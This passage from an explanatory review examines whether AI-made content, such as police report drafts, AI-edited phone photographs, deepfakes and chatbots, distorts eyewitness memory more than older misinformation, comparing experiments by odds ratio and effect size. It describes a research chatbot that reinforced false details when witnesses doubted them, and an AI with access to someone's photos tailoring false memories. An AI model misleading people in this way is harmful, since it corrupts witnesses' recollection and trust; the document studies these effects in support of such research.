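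The experiment by Sim and colleagues supports this concern but does not reproduce an officer's situation. Its participants were not responsible for the accuracy of the summary they read, while an officer has to approve the report and may face questions about it in court. Officers also took part in the event and may read the draft within hours, when their memories are fresher than those of participants who saw a clip a day or two earlier. These differences should make officers harder to mislead. However, an officer may attend several similar incidents in a shift, and an official draft based on a recording may seem more trustworthy than a summary in an online study.

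The error counts from the first part of the study are even less directly relevant to Draft One, because it works from audio and the researchers tested summaries of video. A draft based on audio can miss anything that nobody mentions aloud. It can also attribute a statement to the wrong person, which an officer could find hard to catch, since people often remember what was said better than who said it.

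Officers could write their own account before they see the draft. That would preserve a record that the AI had not influenced, but it would not necessarily protect their memory afterwards. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, people who took a memory test before reading the misleading synopsis later gave the false details more often than people who had not taken one. Writing an account first would also remove much of the convenience of an automatic draft, though such drafts may save little time. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial in which a tool that drafted reports from body-camera audio did not change how long officers took to complete them.

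Checking the draft against the recording is more reliable, because reading a false statement cannot change the footage, but the amount of footage makes this difficult. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, and officers said that prosecutors and other investigators often could not view it. Mustafa and Husain propose attaching a time to every event an AI system reports, so that a reviewer can go straight to that part of the recording. This would help catch false statements but not omissions, since an event missing from the report would have no time attached. They have not tested whether reviewers would use the times or simply approve a draft that matched what they thought they remembered.

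## What changes when AI supplies the false detail

In most misinformation experiments, a researcher chooses the false detail, but nobody planted the mistakes in the AI summaries. Such unintended errors are one way AI might differ from older sources of misinformation. Fakes have also become cheaper to make, they may be harder to spot, and software can tailor them to a particular person. Each difference could expose more people to false details, increase the effect on each person, or both.

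### Cameras that alter the picture

People use their photographs to remember, so an error in a photograph can act as post-event information years later. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the example of a phone that wrongly classifies a bystander as background and removes them. If the photograph turns out to show a crime scene, the photographer may look at it and testify that nobody else was there. They say such automatic filters already exist in Google Photos and other apps. However, people have to choose to use the best-known removal tools, Google's Magic Eraser and Apple's Clean Up.

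Two features of Google's Pixel phones come closer to changing a picture without being asked. One, Auto Best Take on the Pixel 10, takes several photographs at one press of the shutter and produces a picture with everyone's best expression. An earlier version, Best Take, blends similar photographs into one, so the result can show a group smiling together when they never all smiled at once. This is a milder change than the altered expression in the MIT experiment, because each smile was real and occurred within moments of the others. It may also be rare, since Android Authority's reviewer tried for months to get Auto Best Take to work and failed, even after an update gave it its own setting.

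The other feature is Pro Zoom, which *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced for the Pixel 11 Pro in August 2026. Google says that beyond 30x zoom, the phone uses generative AI to rebuild the image with new pixels. These can be wrong. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared a moon photo from the previous year's model with one taken through a telescope, and found many of the phone's craters convincing but not entirely accurate. Photographers usually can't see such distant detail with the naked eye, so they have no memory of it that the picture could contradict. The invented detail would fill a gap in memory, as the false road sign probably did for people who had never noticed the real one.

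Not all automatic photography carries this risk. Magic Capture, also new on the Pixel 11, typically analyses almost 400 frames of a moment and picks the good ones. According to Google's *Stay present while taking pictures with Magic Capture on Pixel 11* (2026), it makes only light edits, such as cropping and unblurring, and only if the user opts in.

Google and Apple tell users about AI edits, but mostly in places where few people are likely to look. In Google Photos, a user has to open the picture's menu, tap "About" and scroll down to "How this was made", which shows "Edited with AI tools" if someone has used a generative tool such as Magic Eraser. The web version doesn't show this section, and Google's help page doesn't explain what the section shows for a Pro Zoom picture. Google also notes in the file details when Best Take has combined several photographs. On iPhones, the information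 panel shows which AI edit someone used, according to an engineer in Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026).

Google also puts an invisible watermark in some AI-edited pictures, but Google (2025) warned that the watermark might not register some small edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. Misinformation experiments use changes of about that size, such as replacing a green jacket with a brown one.

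### Reach and effect

Researchers edited each of the 2002 balloon photographs by hand. Google now lets people edit a picture by typing or saying what they want changed. It introduced this feature on the Pixel 10 in the United States, and *10 ways you can ask Google Photos to edit your photos* (Tran, 2025) announced it for other eligible Android users there. One of the article's examples puts a chihuahua in a pumpkin costume. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* (2026), Apple's new tools can extend a scene beyond the edges of the photograph or show it from a position where the camera never was, using AI to invent whatever the camera did not record.

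These announcements show how easy the edits are to make, but not how often people make them or see the results. The MIT experiment measured how the edits affected people who saw them, and did not measure how many people see such pictures outside the laboratory.

The total harm from an edited photograph depends on how much it affects each witness and how many witnesses see it. In the MIT experiment, edited photographs raised the rate of false answers by 12.5 percentage points. At that rate, a photograph seen by 100 witnesses to the event it shows would produce 12 or 13 extra errors about the changed detail, and one seen by 10,000 would produce 1,250. A fake with half the effect would still do more harm overall if it reached more than twice as many witnesses.

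The number of people who see a fake is a poor guide to the number of false memories it creates. Most people who see a doctored picture of a protest were not there, so they have no memory of their own for it to change. Far fewer people see an edited family photograph, but most of them may have been present when it was taken. Routine edits to family photographs could therefore matter more than a famous fake for people's memories of their own experiences.

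Faster production could also increase the effect on each person. Repetition makes a false detail more persuasive, and someone who can make a false scene in minutes can also make ten versions of it. A viewer who sees several may mistake them for independent evidence.

### Recognising a fake and noticing what is wrong

People are often poor at recognising AI-made material, as the Utah Valley University study found with deepfakes. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people did little better than chance at recognising AI-written text, especially if they seldom used the tools that produce it. Such results depend on the material and soon go out of date as the software improves.

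Even a viewer who knows that AI has altered a photograph may not know which part is false. To reject a false detail, people need to notice that it conflicts with what they saw. To measure how much this matters in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) showed 48 students 15 slides of a staged murder scene, each followed by a description with one false detail. Before the test, they warned all the students that the descriptions contained mistakes. The students chose between the true and false details on each question, and afterwards marked the questions on which they had noticed a conflict.

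The students had noticed only 38% of the false details. Those who received just the general warning answered correctly 90% of the time when they had noticed the false detail and 39% of the time when they had not, compared with 78% on questions about which nobody had misled them. The 39% is significantly below chance, so students who missed the conflict tended to choose the false detail despite the warning. Part of the gap is because people more easily notice conflicts with details they remember well. Higham and colleagues conclude that noticing a conflict also helps in itself, probably because it makes people recall the original detail.

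The benefit of recognising a fake may also fade. A viewer who spots an AI-edited picture today has to remember that judgement, and which detail it applied to, when recalling the scene next year. Recognition does not always prevent an effect even at the time, as Nash found with obviously doctored photographs.

### Warnings before and after

In 1982 Greene, Flynn and Loftus ran what Blank and Launay believe was the first experiment on whether a warning could help people resist misinformation. The false details were in a report supposedly written by a police cadet. The researchers told some participants, either before or after they read it, that the cadet was inexperienced and might have made mistakes. The warning reduced the misinformation effect only when it came first, and even then did not eliminate it. People warned in advance can check each statement against their memory as they read,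 while those warned later may already have accepted the false details.

Later research has found more benefit from late warnings. Blank and Launay pooled experiments that compared people warned just before the memory test with people who received no warning. The warning lowered the average odds ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 for memory of the original detail, and from 4.84 to 2.10 for reports of the suggested detail. On the logarithmic scale they used for their analysis, where zero means no effect, about 31% of the effect on original memory and about 47% of the effect on suggested details remained. They instead describe both effects as reduced to 43% of their original size, a figure that comes from dividing one odds ratio by the other. Because an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, this method would show 29% of the effect on original memory remaining even if a warning had eliminated it.

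Suppose that 80% of people who were never misled remember a detail correctly. An odds ratio of 3.40 then means that 54% of misled people would remember it correctly without a warning, and an odds ratio of 1.47 means that 73% would with one. The warning would recover 19 of the 26 percentage points lost. It also did almost no harm to memory for details that nobody had falsified, which matters because a warning could easily make people doubt those too.

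A label on a photograph is unlikely to work as well, because of its timing. Blank and Launay's warnings came immediately before the test, when people could use them to search their memories. A viewer sees the label with the picture, perhaps months before anyone asks about the scene. Loftus and colleagues cite research in which warnings given before misinformation worked at first but weakened after a long delay. Evidence is mixed on whether warnings help people who have encountered the misinformation several times. In one experiment, a late warning helped only people who had encountered it once, while in a later experiment warnings helped both groups.

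### What a label would have to say

The MIT participants saw a label that called the pictures "enhanced". Blank and Launay would probably not count that as a warning, since they required a message to state or clearly imply that the account might contain misinformation. The label "Edited with AI tools" comes closer to a warning, but it doesn't tell the viewer whether someone removed a stain from a wall or a person from a street.

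More specific warnings seem to work better, though not every analysis has found this. Blank and Launay sorted warnings into four levels, from a hint that there might be mistakes to a statement of exactly which detail was false, and found no significant difference between the levels. That is weak evidence against specific warnings, because only two of their 25 papers tested the most specific kind. Warnings that explained why the researchers had misled people were significantly more effective than the rest, but only three papers tested them.

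Higham and colleagues compared a general warning alone with the same warning plus a colour-coded test. Half of their students took the colour-coded test, which had the misleading questions printed in red and the safe ones in green. These students answered 71% of the red questions correctly and 75% of the green ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Students who had only the general warning answered 59% of the misleading questions correctly and 78% of the safe ones. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a description had misled them, but the students with coloured questions were not.

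In a second experiment, the students had to recall the details themselves. They gave the false detail in answer to 25% of misleading questions after a general warning and 13% after a specific one. All the students in the first experiment received the general warning, so that experiment doesn't show the effect of the general warning alone.

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports a similar result from a different task. In that study, people relied less on a retracted claim if they had first read a detailed explanation of how such claims continue to influence people. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts was less effective.

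For a photograph, the equivalent of the red questions would be a label such as "AI added the military vehicle". Editing software could often produce one because the user has told it what to add. Apple's panel provides some of this information, since it tells viewers that someone used Clean Up and so that something may be missing. But software can't label an error it made by accident, such as an invented crater. The AI label that Sim and colleagues tested did not identify the mistake either. Repeating the MIT experiment with no label, a general label and a specific one would show how much each kind of label protects people.

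### Forgetting which part was the AI's

People who edit their own pictures know at the time what they changed. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that they may later forget and mistake the edited picture for a true record. Zindulka and colleagues found that people do forget AI's part in their own work, although that study tested ideas and sentences, not photographs.

The researchers asked 184 people to think of five short solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each solution. Participants worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For the rest they used a chatbot, and had to paste its ideas instead of typing their own. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone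 or with the chatbot, and did the same for the sentence. The table gives the accuracy that the researchers' statistical model predicts for ideas.

| How the idea arose | How the sentence arose | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79% |
| Alone | With the chatbot | 64% |
| With the chatbot | Alone | 38% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where people who had pasted an idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves later credited themselves with the idea about 60% of the time. The test did not show the idea separately, so they probably judged it by the sentence. Someone who recognises their own sentence may assume that the idea was theirs too. This would also explain why people did much better when the idea and the sentence came from the same source.

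Participants overestimated their performance by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. They also said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar solutions to problems they had worked on, although the researchers had made those solutions distinctive.

These are source-monitoring errors, but not a misinformation effect, because nobody gave the participants a false account of what they had done. The experiment also doesn't show that AI is a worse partner than a person. It had no group that worked with another human, and Zindulka and colleagues cite older studies in which people unknowingly claimed ideas from others they had brainstormed with. Still, after a week many people had lost track of a contribution they had copied and pasted themselves, which is a good reason to record AI edits in the file rather than rely on the editor's memory.

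### False details made for one person

An AI system with access to someone's photographs and messages could build a false detail around real people and places from their life. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention personal targeting as one reason AI-generated disinformation is hard to resist, but neither their photograph experiment nor the one by Sim and colleagues tailored the false details to individuals.

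None of these experiments based the misinformation on facts about a participant's own life. The robbery chatbot adapted its replies to what each witness had typed, but the false details were the same for everyone.

Psychologists have tested personal material without AI, and it seems to encourage false memories. False memories were more common in implantation studies that used personal details, and the doctored videos of simple actions were far more effective when they included the participant.

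Researchers in those studies had to question relatives or film each participant. AI could do similar work for many people at once, though it might make mistakes a relative would not. A wrong name or an unfamiliar kitchen would give the person a reason to doubt the whole scene. To measure the effect of tailoring, researchers could have an AI system write a false story from one participant's details and show it both to that person and to a stranger. They would also need people to write stories from the same details, because a personal story might be just as misleading whoever wrote it.

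## Whether the effect is larger with AI

So far there is no good evidence that a false detail distorts memory more because AI produced it. The most likely exception is a chatbot that confirmed false details, which misled people more than a form with the same questions did. Most other comparisons are between separate experiments, which differ in so many ways that AI may have little to do with their different results.

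### What a fair test needs

In a fair comparison, people from the same pool would watch the same event, be given the same false detail after the same delay and take the same memory test. Researchers would use the same kind of control group and change only whether a person or an AI made the false detail, or the medium used to present it.

Whether a false detail affects memory more when AI produces it is a separate question from whether the medium matters. To test the first, researchers could have a retoucher and an AI program each add the same military vehicle to the same photograph. The two pictures could affect memory differently only if they looked different or if people were told where they came from. To test the second, researchers would put the same false detail into a sentence, a picture, a video or a conversation. AI is relevant to the second question because it makes realistic video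 and responsive conversation cheap to produce.

How participants are recruited can also affect the result. Brassil, Duncan and colleagues (2025) found that people recruited through Prolific were less accurate about an event, and more easily misled, than people in a laboratory or a general online sample. An AI experiment run on Prolific could therefore show a larger effect than an old laboratory experiment even if the use of AI made no difference.

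Several experiments meet some of these conditions.

- Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed the same edits as still pictures and as videos, which can reveal what animation adds, but AI made both versions.
- Chan and colleagues asked the same misleading questions on a form, through a scripted chatbot and through a generative one, which shows what GPT-4's replies added but not whether a person's replies would have added as much.
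- In the MIT experiment with news articles, one AI model produced both a misleading summary and a misleading conversation, so the results bear on conversation and not on AI.
- The Cork experiments compared deepfakes with text about the same invented films and scandals, which tests the medium, but only for public events that participants had not witnessed.
- In the robot experiments, a person and a machine gave the same misinformation, which comes closest to a test of the maker, although the robots only followed scripts.
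- Sim and colleagues gave everyone text from ChatGPT and told some of them that a person had written it, which tests what people believe about the maker.

None of them compares a false detail from generative AI with the same detail from a person in the same medium.

### The results on one scale

Without that experiment, the next best approach is to convert the results of separate experiments to a common scale. In the MIT control group, 66.2% of answers about the edited photographs were correct, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. The figures for people who saw the edited photographs were 53.9% and 20.0 points. The two measures are then

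odds ratio = (66.2 / 33.8) / (53.9 / 46.1) ≈ 1.7

d = (66.2 − 53.9) / √((18.9² + 20.0²) / 2) = 12.3 / 19.5 ≈ 0.63

The d values in the table are based on correct answers, because the misinformation effect is usually defined as a loss of accuracy. For the chatbot experiment, "correct" means any answer that Chan and colleagues did not class as a false memory. Using false answers instead raises d to 0.83 for the edited photographs and leaves it at 1.19 for the videos of edited photographs.

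The traffic-sign experiments each had only one critical question. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who answer correctly, so d can be calculated for these experiments too. The d for Thomas and colleagues is the one they report.

| Source of the false detail | Control | Correct without it | Correct with it | Odds ratio | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
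| AI-edited photographs, MIT | Consistent | 66.2% | 53.9% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| AI videos of edited photographs, MIT | Consistent | 66.2% | 43.8% | 2.5 | 1.19 |
| Question about a traffic sign, 1978 (195 students) | Consistent | 75% | 41% | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| AI summary with the wrong traffic sign, 2026 | Consistent | 83.6% | 44.8% | 6.3 | 0.89 |
| Question about a traffic sign, 1978 (90 people) | Neutral | 63% | 43% | 2.3 | 0.41 |
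| Written synopsis, Thomas and colleagues | Neutral | 57% | 47% | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Online form, Chan and colleagues | Neutral | 89.2% | 78.4% | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| Scripted chatbot, Chan and colleagues | Neutral | 89.2% | 73.2% | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Generative chatbot, Chan and colleagues | Neutral | 89.2% | 63.6% | 4.7 | 1.19 |

The effect is not always larger or always smaller with AI. Among the experiments with a consistent control, those in which AI supplied the false detail produced both the smallest and the largest odds ratios. The odds ratio for the 1978 question falls between them.

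The 1978 experiment with 195 students and the 2026 experiment with an AI summary are the closest match between old and new, because both swapped a stop sign and a yield sign. The odds ratio rose from 4.3 (plausible range about 2.3 to 8, given the sample size) to 6.3 (about 3.7 to 10.5), but chance could easily account for the increase.

The timing also differed. The 2026 participants read the false detail a day or two after the clip and just before the test, while the 195 students went through the whole procedure in one session. In the larger 1978 experiment, which had delays of up to a week, students who read about the false sign just before the test chose correctly 31.5% of the time, well below the 44.8% for the AI summary.

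### Why these figures do not rank the methods

In the table, the 1978 question to the 195 students had a stronger effect than the MIT videos by odds ratio (4.3 against 2.5) but a weaker one by d (0.73 against 1.19). This is mainly because a longer test raises d, and the MIT participants answered 12 critical questions each. If each participant had answered only one of those questions, chosen at random, the same percentages would have given a d of about 0.25 for the photographs and 0.46 for the videos.

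Odds ratios are less sensitive to the length of the test, but they depend on the answers people can give. The MIT participants could say "unsure", which lowered the share of correct answers without adding false ones. Participants in the traffic-sign tests had to choose an answer. Leaving "unsure" answers out of the MIT results raises the odds ratio from 1.7 to 2.0 for the photographs and from 2.5 to 3.1 for the videos.

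The choice of detail may matter even more. For false answers in the MIT experiment, the odds ratio for still photographs was about 3.1 when the edit changed people or surroundings, 1.4 when it changed objects, and 1.3 for the three photographs outside those categories. The same software made all of these edits, and the same participants saw them. Some of the 12 edits hardly misled anyone. Sim and colleagues tested a single detail that had worked before, in clips that, as SmarterArticles notes, had already been used in memory research. It would not be surprising if one proven detail had a larger effect than the average of 12 untried ones, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

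The experiments also differ in how well people could have known the right answer. The MIT participants saw each photograph for about five seconds, but it was the main thing to look at, and the test came minutes later. In the traffic clips, the sign was a small part of a scene in which a car hits someone. Many viewers may never have noticed it, and those who did in the 2026 experiment had a day or more to forget it. People with little or no memory of the sign have little to contradict a false detail, so participants may have been easier to mislead with the AI summary than with the AI photographs.

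The odds ratio also depends on the control group. With Thomas and colleagues' consistent control, their synopsis would have an odds ratio of 4.8 instead of 1.5, so the first four rows of the table are not comparable with the last five.

Changing just the answer options on the final test can remove most of an effect. The modified test changes only the wrong option, as Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) point out, yet Payne and colleagues found an average gap of about four percentage points with it, an odds ratio of only about 1.2. None of the AI experiments used this test.

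Payne and colleagues also warned against simple comparisons across experiments. In their data, control participants remembered more after a delay of at least a day than when tested within a single session, but this does not mean that waiting improves memory. Similarly, it would be rash to attribute every difference between an experiment from 1978 and one from 2026 to AI.

### Ratios and their baselines

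In the best-known MIT result, people shown videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as the control group. In the robbery experiment, misleading questions on an ordinary online form also doubled the rate, from 10.8% with no questions to 21.6%. But the videos added 19.8 percentage points, while the form added 10.8. The ratios are nearly equal only because the robbery experiment had a lower starting rate of error.

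In 1974, Loftus and Palmer raised reports of broken glass from 14% to 32% by changing "hit" to "smashed" in a question. The verb change had a slightly larger effect than the AI videos when measured as a ratio, but a slightly smaller one when measured as a difference (18 percentage points against 19.8). The 1974 groups had only 50 students each, so these small gaps don't reliably show which effect was larger.

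Because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the baseline also limits how large a ratio can be. Studies with easier questions have lower baselines, so they can produce larger ratios. In the MIT experiment, 18.9% of control answers were false, so the rate could rise to at most 5.3 times that. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, the error rate in the neutral condition was 43%, so a misleading synopsis could multiply it by at most 2.3.

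A rate is even harder to interpret without a comparison. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reported that deepfaked film clips altered around half of participants' recollection. That matches the average false-memory rate of 49% for the invented remakes, but people who only read descriptions of the remakes claimed to remember them just as often.

### Compared with fifty years of experiments

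The current version of *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, combines 1,998 results into an average effect of 0.735, with a plausible range for that average of 0.663 to 0.808. The MIT photographs (0.63) and the online form in the robbery experiment (0.64) had slightly smaller effects than average. The MIT videos and the generative chatbot (both 1.19) had larger ones.

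Whether 1.19 is unusually large depends on how much the effects vary across studies. The meta-analysis estimates the variance of the underlying effects at 0.697, a standard deviation of about 0.83. If those effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between −0.1 and 1.6. An effect of 1.19 would then be larger than about 70% of them, and an effect would have to be about 1.8 to reach the top tenth. Shao and colleagues obtained a d of 1.44 without AI, using a written account and a neutral control.

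Blank and Launay's averages allow a similar comparison for odds ratios. In experiments without a warning, they found averages of 3.40 for memory of the original detail and 4.84 for reports of the suggested one. Both MIT picture results are below 3.40, while the AI summary, at 6.3, is well above it. The generative chatbot's 4.7 is also above 3.40, but it is best compared with 4.84 because Chan and colleagues counted how often people accepted the false detail. By that measure, the chatbot's effect is almost exactly average.

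The gap of 0.1 between the MIT photographs and the fifty-year average is too small to be evidence of a difference, because the average itself varies between versions of the meta-analysis. Two earlier versions both used 1,764 results, but the average was 0.739 in one and 0.659 in the other. Most of that change must come from decisions about the data or the analysis. Both also had much wider plausible ranges than the current version, from roughly 0.2 or 0.3 up to about 1.2. The current version has only 13% more results, far too few to make the range six times narrower, so the researchers must have changed how they calculated it.

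The size of the effect varies widely even among experiments that used the same test. In the 44 modified-test results that Payne and colleagues collected, it ranged from 18 points in the expected direction to 6 points in the opposite direction.

### Small samples and unpublished results

Published averages may be too high if researchers don't publish disappointing results. Payne and colleagues rejected this as an explanation for the lack of large effects in the opposite direction, because it would require about 14 unpublished experiments in which misinformation significantly improved memory, which does seem unlikely. But leaving even some experiments that found no effect unpublished would inflate an average. If the true average is below 0.735, the AI results look a little stronger by comparison.

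The effects in the AI experiments could be inflated in the same way. With 50 people in each group, as in the photograph and robbery experiments, a difference needs a d of about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If only significant results attract attention, a true effect of 0.3 will tend to appear in print as 0.4 or more. The MIT team preregistered both experiments, which limits the freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, but an abstract or a newspaper can still lead with the largest of several comparisons. The 2.05, for example, is the largest of the three overall ratios between the control group and the other groups in the photograph experiment. But null results have also been published, including the Cork comparisons of deepfakes with text.

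Small samples also leave the AI effects uncertain. For the edited photographs, d is plausibly between about 0.2 and 1.0. For the videos of edited photographs and for the generative chatbot, the range is about 0.8 to 1.6. The older experiments were not much bigger, with an average of 123 participants each, often divided among several conditions, but the meta-analysis combines 480 of them, so chance errors largely cancel out.

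A fair test would need far more people than any of the MIT experiments had. If AI raised the effect by a d of 0.2, which would be more than a quarter of the average misinformation effect, researchers would need about 390 people in the AI group and another 390 in the human group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The case for a larger effect

The best evidence comes from the robbery experiment, which compared several methods within one study and had a neutral control. Chan and colleagues describe the form as producing "the usual misinformation effect", and its d of 0.64 is consistent with that. The generative chatbot had a d of 1.19. Compared directly with the form, the chatbot produced more false memories, with a d of 0.70 (plausible range about 0.3 to 1.1), a difference nearly as large as the average misinformation effect.

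The MIT videos are the next best evidence. Participants saw them once, minutes after the originals and with a label in view, and still gave many more false answers. Outside the laboratory, people could see AI-edited material after a much longer delay, and repeatedly in different forms. A year after an event, someone might see an edited picture of it, then a video made from that picture, and then discuss the event with a chatbot that was given the caption. The effect might then be much larger than in the experiment.

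The tools have also improved. The MIT team used image and video software from 2024, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In the 2025 Irish political study, the better deepfake produced the highest rate of false memories, 25%, compared with 6% for text.

### The case against it

Most of these arguments show that AI can mislead people, but not that it does so better than a person could. When researchers had people and machines give the same misinformation, the machines were no more effective. In the larger Cork study, 23% of people who saw a deepfake had false memories, compared with 22% of those who read text. Sim and colleagues found no significant difference between readers who thought AI had written a summary and readers who thought a person had.

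In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues reach a similar view of deepfakes. They conclude that the potential of deepfakes to create false memories "might not be 'greater' in magnitude" than that of a convincing story or photograph, although scientists had feared it would be. Loftus worked on the MIT experiments and has no obvious reason to play down the danger. Their claim about chatbots goes further than the evidence allows. They write that chatbots produced more false memories than a "more conventional method" of interviewing, but the comparison was with an online form, and no human interviewer took part.

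The effects of the MIT pictures would also shrink with a neutral control. If misinformation accounted for the same share of the gap as in the text experiments, roughly 30% to 65%, the effect size d would be 0.2 to 0.4 for the photographs and 0.4 to 0.8 for the videos.

The robbery result is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker than it first appears. The scripted chatbot is a better comparison than the form for estimating what generative AI added, and the generative chatbot's advantage over it was only 0.38, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.8. The generative chatbot's advantage over the form also fell from 0.70 to 0.34 within a week, and police and courts usually hear from witnesses much later than that.

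Finished pictures, videos and texts probably don't have a larger effect when they are made with AI, because the false detail is fixed before anyone sees it and a skilled person could have produced nearly the same thing. It is less clear whether AI has a larger effect in conversation. When a witness in the robbery experiment doubted the tattoo, the chatbot gave a reason to believe in it, which a photograph or form cannot do. A determined human interviewer can, but nobody has yet compared chatbots with such interviewers.
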